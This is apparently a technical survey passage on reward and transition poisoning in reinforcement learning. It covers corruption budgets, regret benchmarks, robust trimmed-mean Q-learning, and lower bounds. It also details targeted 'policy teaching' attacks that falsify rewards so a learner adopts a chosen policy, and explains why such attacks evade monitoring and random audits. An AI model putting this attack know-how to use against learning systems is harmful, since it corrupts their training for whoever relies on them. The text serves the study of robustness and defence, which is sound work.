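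Hindsight regret is also hard to interpret when the adversary adapts. In the example, L has a high total only because the learner kept choosing R, and a learner that had always chosen L would have earned nothing.

Names for these adversaries vary between papers. Ito uses "oblivious" for an adversary that sees the action probabilities but not the chosen action, while other papers often use it for one that fixes everything in advance. For Sun and colleagues, a "black-box" attacker doesn't know the learner's policy, but for Li and colleagues it doesn't know the environment's dynamics. A safer specification lists separately what the adversary knows about the environment and about the learner's algorithm, current policy and current action.

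### How to count the changes

A contamination rate limits the share of false samples. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), the learner sees a false reward with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and the true reward otherwise. The attacker chooses the false value, but the steps at which it appears are random. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the learner sees about 100 false rewards in 10,000 steps and about 10,000 in a million.

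Lykouris and colleagues instead count corrupted episodes and let the adversary choose which ones to corrupt, so it can use its whole budget at the start. In the earlier example of active arm elimination, controlling the first 178 rounds was enough to ruin a run of a million rounds. The same number of false rewards scattered at random would have made almost no difference. Counting episodes also ignores the size of each change, so altering one reward by 0.001 counts the same as replacing the whole MDP. Sun and colleagues count poisoned iterations but also limit the change within each one. They call this limit $\epsilon$, which here is a size and not a rate.

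Chen and colleagues add up magnitudes, with separate totals for rewards and transitions. For episode $t$,

$$c_t^r=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{s,a}\left|R_t(s,a,h)-R(s,a)\right|,$$

$$c_t^p=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\left|P_t(s'\mid s,a,h)-P(s'\mid s,a)\right|,$$

except that only the starting state counts at $h=1$. Take episodes of ten steps that start with a sound pump. A meter that shows 0.9 instead of 0.4 for running a worn pump costs $9\times0.5=4.5$ per episode. A bearing that raises the chance of wear from 0.2 to 0.3 costs $10\times0.2=2$. Because of the maximum, the meter costs 4.5 even if the learner never runs a worn pump, and the adversary could falsify every other reward by up to 0.5 in those nine steps at no extra cost.

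Wei and colleagues combine both kinds of change in one number. They scale the rewards to lie between 0 and $1/H$ and compare the undiscounted Bellman operator of the base MDP, $\mathcal{T}$, with that of the corrupted MDP, $\mathcal{T}_t$:

$$c_t=H\,\max_{s,a}\,\max_{V}\left|(\mathcal{T}V)(s,a)-(\mathcal{T}_tV)(s,a)\right|.$$

Here $V$ can give each state any value between 0 and 1. Scaling reduces the meter's error to 0.05, so it counts as $10\times0.05=0.5$. The bearing moves a probability of 0.1 between states whose values can differ by 1, so it counts as $10\times0.1=1$. The bearing is now the larger change because this formula includes how much future reward a transition can affect.

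From these numbers, they compute two totals over $T$ episodes:

$$C^a=\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t,\qquad C^r=\sqrt{T\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t^2}.$$

$C^a$ is $T$ times the arithmetic mean of the $c_t$, and $C^r$ is $T$ times their root mean square. If $c_t=0.01$ in each of 10,000 rounds, both are 100. If $c_t=1$ in 100 of those rounds and 0 in the rest, $C^a$ is still 100, but $C^r$ is $\sqrt{10{,}000\times100}=1{,}000$. Some regret bounds contain $C^a$ and others $C^r$. Since $\sqrt{T}$ is 100 here, corrupting 100 rounds with $c_t=1$ would raise a bound of $\sqrt{T}+C^a$ from 100 to 200, but a bound of $\sqrt{T}+C^r$ from 100 to 1,100. Chen and colleagues use $C^r$ differently, for the total reward corruption.

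Summed budgets work poorly when an adversary fully controls one step of every episode, for example through a single vulnerable router in a network. That step can add as much as 2 to the transition total in each episode, so the total grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and so does any regret bound that includes it. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) therefore limits the number of steps that the adversary controls and lets it choose any transitions at those steps.

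### What the learner should be compared with

In an example environment with one state, action L normally gives a reward of 0.6 and action R gives 0.5. In 400 of 1,000 rounds, an adversary changes the actual rewards to 0 for L and 1 for R. A learner that always plays L earns 360 in total, and one that always plays R earns 700.

| Benchmark | Reward to match | Shortfall of always L | Shortfall of always R |
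|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy in the base MDP, using base rewards throughout | 600 | 0 | 100 |
| Best fixed policy in the corrupted sequence | 700 | 340 | 0 |
| Best policy for each round (dynamic regret) | 760 | 400 | 60 |
| Minimax value | 360 | 0 | None (340 above) |

The minimax value applies when the learner knows the base rewards and the adversary may set any rewards between 0 and 1 in 400 rounds. The adversary could set both rewards to 0 in those rounds, so no learner can be sure of more than $600\times0.6=360$. Always playing R earned more only because this adversary raised R's reward. In the worst case it would have earned 300.

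Always playing L therefore does not fall short of the base MDP's optimum or the minimax value, but it earns only about half as much as the best fixed policy in the corrupted sequence. If the 400 changes had been false readings, always playing L would actually have earned 600, and the base MDP would have been the right benchmark.

Ito shows that regret on the original losses and regret on the corrupted losses differ by at most $2C$, where $C$ is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any action's expected loss. In the example, $C=400\times0.6=240$, so the two regrets can differ by up to 480, and they differ by 340 for a learner that always plays L. Jin and colleagues give a similar limit for MDPs, on the order of the sum of their transition and loss corruption measures. A bound on either regret therefore gives a bound on the other, but the added term can be far larger than the original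 bound.

A single paper may use two benchmarks. Lykouris and colleagues first define regret against the best policy for each episode's own MDP. They then replace this with regret in the base MDP plus $CH$, since each of the $C$ corrupted episodes can add at most $H$ to the regret.

A benchmark also has to specify which policies the learner is compared with. When transitions change, the best policy may depend on the history of the episode, so Schlisselberg and colleagues analyse regret against Markov policies and history-dependent policies separately. When the adversary falsifies observations, the starting distribution also matters. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that in some problems no single policy achieves the minimax value from every starting distribution.

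### Drift and attack

Environments also change without an attacker. Lykouris and colleagues give click fraud and patients who don't follow prescriptions as examples of outliers in the data. Only the fraudster has an interest in misleading anyone, but the corruption count includes both in the same way. *Constrained Online Two-stage Stochastic Optimization* (2023) likewise uses one count for malicious false inputs and for shifts in the underlying distributions.

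A theorem that holds against an adaptive adversary also covers drift of the same total size, measured in the same way. A theorem about drift doesn't carry over to an adaptive adversary if its proof assumes that the changes don't depend on the learner's behaviour. An attacker can deliberately corrupt the few samples a learner has of its best action, which drift would do only by chance.

Research on drift also often counts switches between environments instead of corrupted episodes. Suppose a better bearing, installed midway through 10,000 episodes, permanently halves the chance of wear. That is one switch, but 5,000 corrupted episodes if corruption is measured against the original pump. An attacker who corrupts 100 isolated episodes can cause up to 200 switches, because the environment changes back each time. Drift research also often uses dynamic regret, which makes sense for the new bearing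 because the original pump no longer exists. An attack on the records leaves the pump unchanged, so regret should still be measured on the original pump.

Jin and colleagues measure transition corruption from whichever transition function makes the total smallest, so they don't have to specify a true environment. This is convenient when the environment drifts but can mislead after an attack. If someone falsifies the same transition in the same way in 6,000 of 10,000 episodes, the false transition function minimises the total, and the 4,000 unaltered episodes count as corrupted.

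### A form for papers and systems

The two right-hand columns show the form filled in for the main results of Wei and colleagues and Jin and colleagues. For a real system, some answers will be unknown, in which case the cautious choice is to assume the stronger adversary, such as one that sees each action.

| Question | Wei and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What does the adversary change (real rewards or transitions, records, observations, actions, a simulator or model)? | Rewards and transitions | Losses and transitions |
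| What does it know about the environment and the learner's algorithm? | No stated limit | It knows the algorithm |
| What has it seen before it makes each change? | All earlier episodes | Nothing, since it fixes every change in advance |
| How does the budget count changes (rate, episodes, magnitude, controlled steps)? | Summed magnitude, as $C^a$ or $C^r$ | Summed magnitude for transitions, no limit on the total for losses |
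| How large can a single change be? | Rewards stay between 0 and $1/H$ | Losses stay between 0 and 1 |
| Does the learner know the budget? | No | No |
| What feedback does the learner get? | Bandit | Bandit |
| Whose rewards count? | Those of the base MDP | Those of the corrupted MDPs |
| What is the benchmark? | Best policy in the base MDP | Best fixed policy in the corrupted sequence |
| Where will the user run the learned policy? | For the user to fill in | For the user to fill in |

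## When a fixed share of the rewards is false

Suppose an adversary falsifies each reward the learner sees with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of everything else, and draws the false rewards for each state and action from a fixed distribution. Statisticians call this Huber contamination. Like the rigged meter, it gives the learner data from one fixed but wrong MDP. Someone relying on a convergence theorem then needs to know how wrong the learned values can be and whether a different algorithm can do better.

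### Convergence to the wrong values

If the false rewards for action $a$ in state $s$ average $c(s,a)$, the mean of the observed rewards is

$$\tilde R(s,a)=(1-\varepsilon)R(s,a)+\varepsilon\,c(s,a).$$

Q-learning with the usual step sizes then converges with probability 1 to the optimal values for $\tilde R$ instead of $R$ (Maity and Mitra 2024, Theorem 1).

Their Theorem 2 shows that the wrong values can be arbitrarily far from the right ones, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The proof uses an MDP with five states. In state 1, action L gives a reward of $d$ and action R gives $-d$. Either action then leads with probability $p$ to a state where the reward is 1 per step, and otherwise to a state where it is 0 forever. From a state with reward 1, the process stays there for another step with probability $p$ and otherwise moves to a state with reward 0. The future rewards after L and R have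 the same discounted value, $\beta=\gamma p/(1-\gamma p)$, so the actions differ only in their immediate reward.

The adversary sometimes shows $-C$ after L and $C$ after R, where

$$C=\frac{(2-\varepsilon)d+\kappa}{\varepsilon}$$

and $\kappa$ is any positive number. With $d=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\kappa=1$, the false rewards have size 299. The observed mean for L is $0.99\times1-0.01\times299=-2$, and for R it is 2. Each value moves by 3, and R now looks like the better action.

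| Action in state 1 | True value | Limit of Q-learning | Limit if the learner caps rewards at size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | $1+\beta$ | $-2+\beta$ | $0.98+\beta$ |
| R | $-1+\beta$ | $2+\beta$ | $-0.98+\beta$ |

In general the values move by $2d+\kappa$, and the adversary can make $\kappa$ arbitrarily large. But the reward the learner actually loses is limited. By choosing R instead of L, the learner loses a reward of 2, once, whether the table is wrong by 3 or by 3 million.

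The attack also depends on the learner accepting a reading of 299 when no true reward is larger than 1. If the learner clips every reading to between −1 and 1, the false rewards become −1 and 1, and each value moves by only 0.02. The adversary could then reverse the order only if $(1-\varepsilon)d<\varepsilon$, which here means $d<0.0101$.

The same reasoning works for any MDP whose true rewards lie between −1 and 1. If readings are capped, contamination moves each mean reward by at most $2\varepsilon$ and therefore each optimal value by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. One action can become better than another only if their values were within $4\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of each other. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, this gap is 2% of the range of possible values. Such near-ties may be common when $\gamma$ is close to 1, because a single action often makes little difference to a long sum of rewards.

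For the pump, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the corresponding bound is $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)=20\varepsilon$. Servicing a worn pump is better than running it by 0.36, so the bound guarantees the right choice up to $\varepsilon=1.8\%$. But an adversary limited to readings between 0 and 1 would have to falsify about 27% of them to reverse that choice, by showing 1 for running a worn pump and 0 for running a sound one.

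Earlier research reached similar conclusions for learners that minimise costs. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (2019) proves that Q-learning still converges when the falsification is bounded, and describes how the limit depends on the false costs. An attacker can use this dependence to aim for a chosen policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (2021) restates Huang and Zhu's theorem that small changes to the costs move the limit only slightly.

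### How far a small change can move the values

An adversary that replaces next states instead of rewards also leaves a fixed but wrong MDP, and one bound covers both kinds of change. Let $\delta_R$ be the largest change in any mean reward. Let $\delta_P$ be the most probability that the adversary moves from some next states to others for any state-action pair, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The span of $V^*$ is the gap between its largest and smallest entries. If $\tilde Q^*$ is the optimal table of the corrupted MDP, then

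$$d(Q^*,\tilde Q^*)\le\frac{\delta_R+\gamma\,\delta_P\,\mathrm{span}(V^*)}{1-\gamma}.$$

To derive this, write $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}$ for the Bellman operator of the corrupted MDP. Each table is the fixed point of its own operator, so

$$d(Q^*,\tilde Q^*)=d(\mathcal{T}Q^*,\tilde{\mathcal{T}}\tilde Q^*)\le d(\mathcal{T}Q^*,\tilde{\mathcal{T}}Q^*)+d(\tilde{\mathcal{T}}Q^*,\tilde{\mathcal{T}}\tilde Q^*).$$

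The last term is at most $\gamma\,d(Q^*,\tilde Q^*)$ by contraction. The term before it compares two operators applied to the same table. The operators' rewards differ by at most $\delta_R$. Moving probability $\delta_P$ from the best next state to the worst changes the average next-state value by $\delta_P\,\mathrm{span}(V^*)$, which is then multiplied by $\gamma$. Collecting the terms in $d(Q^*,\tilde Q^*)$ gives the bound.

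Take $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, so that values lie between 0 and 100. By replacing one sample in a thousand, an adversary limited to the same range of rewards can achieve $\delta_R=0.001$ or $\delta_P=0.001$. The change in rewards costs up to $0.001/0.01=0.1$, and the change in transitions up to

$$\frac{0.99\times0.001\times100}{0.01}=9.9.$$

The span often makes the bound much smaller than this. For the pump, the span is 0.85, so raising the chance of wear from 0.20 to 0.21 changes the optimal values by at most 0.076. The true change is about 0.06, whereas Csáji and Monostori's more general formula gave a bound of 1.8.

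A version of the bound for a single policy in two MDPs is known as the simulation lemma. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states it with the largest possible value instead of the span. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why this form is loose. Its proof assumes that the corrupted transitions can divert a fresh share of probability at every step, even from paths that they have already diverted. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. After $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\delta_P)^t$, and for rewards between 0 and 1 the value error is at most

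$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\delta_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta_P)}.$$

This formula gives 9.0 instead of 9.9, and it is exact in this example. A state gives a reward of 1 per step forever, but in the false records it moves with probability 0.001 per step to a state that never gives a reward. Its true value is 100 and its apparent value is 91.0. The difference between the formulas grows with $\delta_P$. At $\delta_P = 0.02$, the simulation lemma's bound is 198, although no error can exceed 100, while Lobel and Parr's bound is 66.

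Lobel and Parr also bound what the learner loses by using a policy that is optimal in the corrupted MDP. In that MDP, this policy does at least as well as the truly optimal one, so it can do worse in the base MDP only because the two policies' values in the corrupted MDP are wrong. The loss is therefore at most twice the value error. That bound is 0.2 for the rewards in the example and about 18 for the transitions.

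### Replacing the latest reward with a trimmed mean

A cap works only if someone knows the range of the true rewards. When true rewards are occasionally very large, a low cap distorts them and a high one lets damaging false rewards through. Maity and Mitra designed a version of Q-learning that uses the past rewards for each state-action pair to determine which rewards are extreme.

Their adversary sees everything the learner sees and chooses which iterations to corrupt, but at every point in the run, the corrupted share of iterations so far can be at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the first 99 iterations must be clean, which rules out the kind of early attack that defeated active arm elimination. The learner gets a fresh sample for every state-action pair at each iteration and proceeds as follows.

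1. It stores every reward it has seen for each pair.
2. It splits a pair's $M$ stored rewards into two halves. In one half it finds the cutoffs below and above which a share $\zeta=8\varepsilon+24\ln(4/\delta_1)/M$ of the rewards lie, where $\delta_1$ is a small probability of failure. In the other half it replaces everything beyond a cutoff by the cutoff itself, and then takes the average.
3. It caps this trimmed mean at a threshold that tightens as data accumulate.
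4. It makes the usual Q-learning update with the result in place of the latest reward.

In the five-state example, 99% of the stored rewards for L are 1 and 1% are −299. With enough data, $\zeta$ is close to 8%, so both cutoffs are 1 and the trimmed mean is exactly 1. If the user instead gives the algorithm an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1%, $\zeta$ falls to about 0.8%, the lower cutoff is −299, and the algorithm keeps every false reward. Its estimate is then about −2, the same as ordinary Q-learning's.

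The cap in step 3 is needed mainly for the proof. The usual argument that the noise from random next states averages out requires the table to stay bounded with certainty. A trimmed mean is accurate only with high probability, and only once it has enough samples, so without the cap, one extreme estimate of a mean reward could violate that requirement.

If true rewards have size at most $\bar r$ and $\varepsilon<1/16$, Theorem 4 says that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the largest error in the table after $T$ iterations is at most

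$$\frac{d_0}{T}+O\!\left(\frac{\bar r}{(1-\gamma)^{5/2}}\,\frac{\log T}{\sqrt T}\sqrt{\log\frac{SAT}{\delta}}+\frac{\bar r\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $d_0$ is the error at the start. The terms with $T$ match known rates for clean data. The last term is a bias that more data don't remove. In their abstract, Maity and Mitra give the bias as $O(\varepsilon)$, but the theorem and its proof have $\sqrt\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ that is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

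For rewards with a known range, this guarantee is worse than that of ordinary Q-learning with capped readings, whose bias is at most $2\bar r\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The bias term in this guarantee also contains a large constant factor $C$, which *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) gives as $20\sqrt3$, or about 35. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ the bias bound is then $3.5\bar r/(1-\gamma)$, but two tables within the possible range can differ by at most $2\bar r/(1-\gamma)$. The algorithm can do far better than its bound, as the five-state example shows. Still, the argument for using a trimmed mean depends on the rewards having an unknown or very wide range. The 2024 paper extends the theorem to such rewards if the learner has bounds on their means and variances.

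### Why some error remains

Maity and Mitra conjectured in 2024 that a bias of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is unavoidable, and proved it in a later paper for rewards with bounded variance. The proof constructs two environments that produce identical data.

Each environment has one state and one action, with $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\gamma=0.9$ and a reward variance of at most 1. In the first, the true reward is 10 with probability of about 0.25% and otherwise 0, so the mean is 0.025. In the second, the nonzero reward is −10 instead of 10, so the mean is −0.025. When the adversary replaces a reward in the first environment, it shows −10 half of the time, 10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise; in the second, it does the same with the signs reversed. In both environments, the learner sees 10 in 0.5% of samples, −10 in another 0.5%, and 0 in the rest. The true values are 0.25 and −0.25, so every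 estimate is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the two environments, no matter how much data the learner has.

In general, no algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant times $\bar\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\bar\sigma$ bounds the standard deviation of the rewards. The square root arises because a limit on the variance allows rewards of size $\bar\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$ in a share $\varepsilon$ of the samples, and these contribute about $\bar\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ to the mean. If the rewards have a fixed range, this construction fails for small $\varepsilon$ because it would need rewards outside the range. The 2024 conjecture therefore doesn't hold for bounded rewards, where capping leaves a bias of order $\varepsilon$.

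The bias can even be zero if each state-action pair always gives the same true reward, as in the pump. When $\varepsilon<1/2$, more than half of the readings for each pair will eventually be exactly right, and Maity and Mitra point out that the median then recovers the true reward.

### Learning along a single trajectory

A real learner rarely gets a sample for every state-action pair at once. In the asynchronous setting of *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning*, it sees one pair per step while following a fixed policy that tries every action. This policy must be able to reach every state from every other, and its visits must not follow a fixed cycle. The adversary leaves next states correct but corrupts each reward with probability $\varepsilon$. It can use the whole history to choose the false value, so the data may no longer come from any fixed MDP.

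The algorithm is nearly the same as before, but it sets an implausible estimate to zero instead of capping it. It also treats all rewards as zero during an initial period, until every pair probably has enough samples. Let $\lambda_{\min}$ be the long-run share of steps that the least-visited pair receives. If an operator flips a coin to decide whether to run or service the pump, the pump is worn in one step out of six, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is 1/12. For a run of a million steps and $\delta=0.05$, the initial period then lasts about 14,800 steps.

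When the states are independent draws from the stationary distribution, the error is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}^{3/2}(1-\gamma)^{5/2}\sqrt T}+\frac{\sqrt\varepsilon}{\lambda_{\min}(1-\gamma)},$$

leaving out logarithms and the scale of the rewards. For a single unbroken trajectory, the proof has to deal with dependence between successive states, and the algorithm does this by discarding most of the data. It keeps every $\tau$-th sample, where $\tau$ is the chain's mixing time (roughly how long it takes to forget its starting state) multiplied by a logarithmic factor. With a million steps and $\delta=0.05$, that factor is 26, so the learner uses at most one sample in 26. The statistical term grows by $\sqrt\tau$, while the bias stays the same.

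Another variant doesn't require knowing bounds on the rewards' means and variances. It replaces the unknown bound in the original threshold with $t^p$, where $p\ge1$ is a whole number. If the bound is 1,000 and $p=5$, $t^p$ exceeds it after four steps. The proof is harder because the table could in principle grow as large as $T^p$. Maity and Mitra handle this with a concentration inequality for sums whose steps have a loose bound that always holds and a tight one that holds with high probability.

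The factor $1/\lambda_{\min}$ in the bias suggests that an adversary can do extra damage through rarely visited pairs. For the coin-flipping operator, this factor multiplies the bias bound by 12. But the lower bound lacks this factor, so as of 2026 it was not known whether the extra damage was unavoidable or due to a weakness of the algorithm.

### When next states are false too

*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) removes this factor and also lets the adversary replace the observed next state. The adversary corrupts each reward with probability $\varepsilon_R$ and each next state with probability $\varepsilon_Y$.

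False next states create a difficulty that false rewards don't. The learner needs the average of $\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ over next states $s'$, but ordinary Q-learning changes its table at every step, so samples from different steps don't share a mean. The algorithm therefore freezes the table for a batch of steps, so that the honest samples for each state-action pair in the batch share a mean and the learner can average them. The learner estimates mean rewards with trimmed means, as before, and updates the whole table once at the end of the batch.

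The remaining error is of order

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{5/2}\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}T}}+\max\left(\frac{\varepsilon_Y}{(1-\gamma)^2},\ \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_R}}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

again without logarithms and the scale of the rewards. If only rewards are false, the bias now has the same order as the lower bound, so rarely visited pairs need not amplify random contamination. This depends on the adversary not choosing when to strike. If it could choose, it could concentrate its 1% of false steps on a pair that receives one step in 12, and falsify 12% of that pair's rewards.

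The theorem requires a lot of data. For the coin-flipping operator with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.05$, its condition on $T$ holds only when $T$ is at least about 5.2 million steps. In that many steps, the learner updates its table about 310 times.

For next states, the algorithm clips the values it averages to a range $\pm B$. This clipping never changes anything, because Maity and Mitra prove that the table's values never leave this range, and a false next state is still one of the MDP's states. The learner therefore takes a plain average, with a bias of order $\varepsilon_Y/(1-\gamma)^2$, the same order that the perturbation bound gives for ordinary Q-learning when only next states are false. Unlike ordinary Q-learning, the algorithm protects against unbounded false rewards, which would otherwise enlarge the table's values and make every false next state more harmful.

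Maity and Mitra give no lower bound for false next states, but Lobel and Parr's example leads to one for a learner that gets separate samples for each state-action pair. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 and, in 0.1% of the learner's samples, leads to a worthless state. The state is worth 91.0 if those samples are real and 100 if an adversary faked them all. The learner can't distinguish these cases, so its estimate must be off by at least 4.5 in one of them.

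A learner on an unbroken trajectory could avoid this problem by reading the true next state from the start of the following record, which the adversary doesn't falsify in this model. The proof rules this out by drawing the states independently. Maity and Mitra say the proof extends to single trajectories.

In their simulations, with 100 states, 40 actions and $\gamma=0.5$, the batched algorithm stayed close to the true values while ordinary Q-learning had large errors. The false rewards were −1 million or −100 million, while the environment's mean rewards were at most 10. Even a very generous cap on rewards would have weakened such an attack, but the simulations compared the batched algorithm only with uncapped Q-learning. Some runs used $\varepsilon=0.2$, although the trimming rule requires $\varepsilon$ to be below 1/12.

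### What the user must supply

All three algorithms need to know the length of the run and the discount factor in advance. The other requirements differ.

| Algorithm | False feedback | Order of the remaining bias | What else the user must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous (2024) | Rewards | $\sqrt\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ | $\varepsilon$; bounds on the rewards, or on their means and variances |
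| Asynchronous | Rewards | $\sqrt\varepsilon/(\lambda_{\min}(1-\gamma))$ | $\varepsilon$; $\lambda_{\min}$; the mixing time for a single trajectory; bounds on means and variances, except in one variant |
| Batched | Rewards and next states | $\max(\varepsilon_Y/(1-\gamma)^2,\ \sqrt{\varepsilon_R}/(1-\gamma))$ | $\varepsilon_R$; $\lambda_{\min}$; bounds on means and variances |

The user can estimate $\lambda_{\min}$ from visit counts, although Maity and Mitra know of no finite-time guarantee for an algorithm that does so, even with clean data. They show that the user can replace $\varepsilon$ with an upper bound, but the bias then depends on that bound instead of the true rate. Assuming 4% when the true rate is 1% doubles the bias term. It is more dangerous to assume too low a rate, as the cutoff at −299 showed.

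The user may be unable to estimate $\varepsilon$ from the corrupted data. In the example with rewards of 10 and −10, an uncorrupted environment that produced each of them 0.5% of the time would give the same readings. The bound on $\varepsilon$ therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as an audit that checks randomly chosen records against their source. If 300 such records are all correct, the user can be about 95% confident that $\varepsilon$ is below 1%.

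## When the training environment is altered to favour a chosen policy

An adversary who chooses which 1% of a learner's rewards to falsify can do far more harm than the same number of random errors would. Suppose the adversary wants the learner to adopt a particular *target policy* and alters the feedback so that this policy looks best. A learner with low regret soon stops trying other policies, so the adversary then needs to falsify almost nothing.

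### From low regret to few departures

Suppose the altered feedback comes from a fixed corrupted MDP in which the target policy is better than the alternatives by a gap $g$. This means that a learner loses at least $g$ in expected reward if it takes any other action once, in any state and at any step, and then returns to the target policy. We call each such action a departure.

To compare the learner's policy with the target policy, start from the target policy and switch to the learner's choices one step at a time. A switch costs nothing where the two policies agree and at least $g$ where they differ. The learner's expected loss in an episode is therefore at least $g$ times its expected number of departures. Adding up all $K$ episodes gives

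$$\mathbb{E}[\text{departures}]\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Regret}(K)]}{g},$$

where the regret is that in the corrupted MDP. With a regret of 1,000 over a million episodes and $g=0.1$, there are at most about 10,000 departures, so the learner follows the target policy throughout at least 99% of the episodes.

If the corrupted MDP is identical to the base MDP wherever the learner follows the target policy, the attacker has to falsify feedback only when the learner departs from that policy. A learner with lower regret departs less often, so the attacker has less feedback to falsify. For example, if each departure adds at least 0.1 to regret, a regret of 100 allows at most 1,000 departures. The number of departures depends on the learner's actual regret, so the attack can work even when the proven bound is too loose to be informative.

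At the same time, the learner's regret in the base MDP can be very large. Suppose each episode has ten steps with true rewards between 0 and 1, and the target policy earns 0.5 less per episode than the best policy. Following the target policy for a million episodes would give a regret of 500,000. Each episode with a departure can reduce this by at most 10, so 10,000 such episodes can reduce it by at most 100,000. The learner's regret in the base MDP is therefore at least 400,000.

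The rigged meter in the pump example gave more false readings than the attack needed. It showed 0.9 for running a worn pump, so once the learner had settled on running, it gave a false reading at every step. An attacker can produce the same policy by falsifying only the reward for servicing a worn pump, and the false readings then stop when the learner stops servicing. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a worn pump, always running is worth 4, while servicing once and then always running is worth 5.53. If the meter shows −1.63 instead of 0 for servicing, the second option is worth only 3.90, which is 0.1 less than always running.

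### Why training looks normal

During this attack, the learner's measured reward rises as it services the pump less often and receives fewer readings of −1.63. Its prediction errors shrink because all the data come from one fixed MDP. Regret computed from the readings grows slowly. Other no-regret algorithms end up with the same policy, so their agreement is not evidence that the policy is right.

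Even testing the finished policy on an uncorrupted pump doesn't reveal the attack. The policy earns 0.4 per step once the pump is worn, as the learner expects, because the readings for running were accurate during training. To discover that the pump can earn 0.83 per step, the user has to test a different policy without the attacker present or already know what a good policy earns.

A random audit can also miss the attack. If one record in 1,000 is false, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no false records. But every record of servicing a worn pump is false, so checking a few of those would reveal the attack. An audit should therefore sample each action separately, including those the learner has abandoned. The trimmed means of Maity and Mitra don't help, because all the stored rewards for servicing a worn pump are −1.63.

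### The cost of changing rewards or transitions

In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) worked out this argument for learners that maximise their undiscounted average reward per step over one unbroken run. Their attacker knows the base MDP but not the learner's algorithm. They assume that every policy keeps returning to every state, and they require the target policy's average reward to exceed that of every other policy by a margin $m$.

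It is enough to check the policies that differ from the target policy in a single state. With 100 states and two actions, there are 100 of these, compared with $2^{100}-1$ alternatives in total. Let $\rho_\dagger$ be the target policy's average reward, and $\rho_{s,a}$ that of the policy that differs only by taking action $a$ in state $s$. If this policy spends a share $\mu_{s,a}$ of its time in $s$, the attacker must lower the reward for $a$ in $s$ by

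$$\chi(s,a)=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\rho_{s,a}-\rho_\dagger+m}{\mu_{s,a}}\right).$$

For example, if the alternative policy earns 0.2 more per step than the target policy and spends a quarter of its time in $s$, and the margin is 0.1, the reward has to fall by $0.3/0.25=1.2$. Reductions calculated this way are the smallest reward changes that work without altering the target policy's rewards.

Over $T$ steps, the expected number of departures is then at most

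$$\frac{\mu_{\max}}{m}\left(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Regret}(T)]+2V_{\max}\right),$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest $\mu_{s,a}$. The ratio $m/\mu_{\max}$ corresponds to the gap $g$. $V_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of any state under the target policy, measured relative to the policy's average reward. It doesn't grow with $T$, and it accounts for the start and end of the run. The expected total change to the rewards is at most this number of departures times the largest $\chi$.

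Rakhsha and colleagues also consider a learner that plans with the altered rewards instead of collecting feedback. The attacker can then succeed without changing any reward by more than the largest $\chi$, but must change at least one reward by at least $\alpha/2$ times that amount. $\alpha$ is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs. In their simulated environment $\alpha$ is 0.1, so the upper bound is 20 times the lower bound.

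A reward attack always exists in this model because rewards have no lower limit, so a large enough penalty can outweigh any action's advantage. Changing transitions can penalise an action only by making it lead to worse states. If every state and action gives the same reward, all policies earn the same average whatever the transitions are, and no transition attack can make the target policy better than the others. The paper gives a sufficient condition for a transition attack to exist, which is roughly that each competing action would be worse than the target action by a large enough margin if it led almost always to the state that is worst under the target policy.

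The simulations used four states and two actions, and the target policy was to move right everywhere. Reward attacks were possible at every margin tested, up to 1, though their cost rose with the margin. Transition attacks became impossible above a margin of 0.85. The online tests used UCRL, the predecessor of UCRL2, as the learner, with a margin of 0.1 and results averaged over 20 runs. When the attacker altered only the feedback for actions that departed from the target policy, UCRL adopted that policy and the attacker's average cost per step tended to zero. Attacks that could also alter the target policy's own feedback had a lower cost against the planning learner, but against UCRL their total cost grew in proportion to time.

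Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) cover discounted rewards as well in an extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*. They replace regret with the number of suboptimal steps, which has known bounds for Q-learning. They also find that changing rewards and transitions together can take the attacker less effort than changing either alone.

### When a limit on the readings protects the learner

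A reading of −1.63 is easy to reject for a pump whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) therefore study what an attacker can achieve if it may change each reward by at most $\Delta$. Their attacker knows the MDP and sees the learner's Q-table, so it can adapt each false reward to the table's current values. The usual convergence theorem for Q-learning may then not apply, as with the meter that reacts to the learner.

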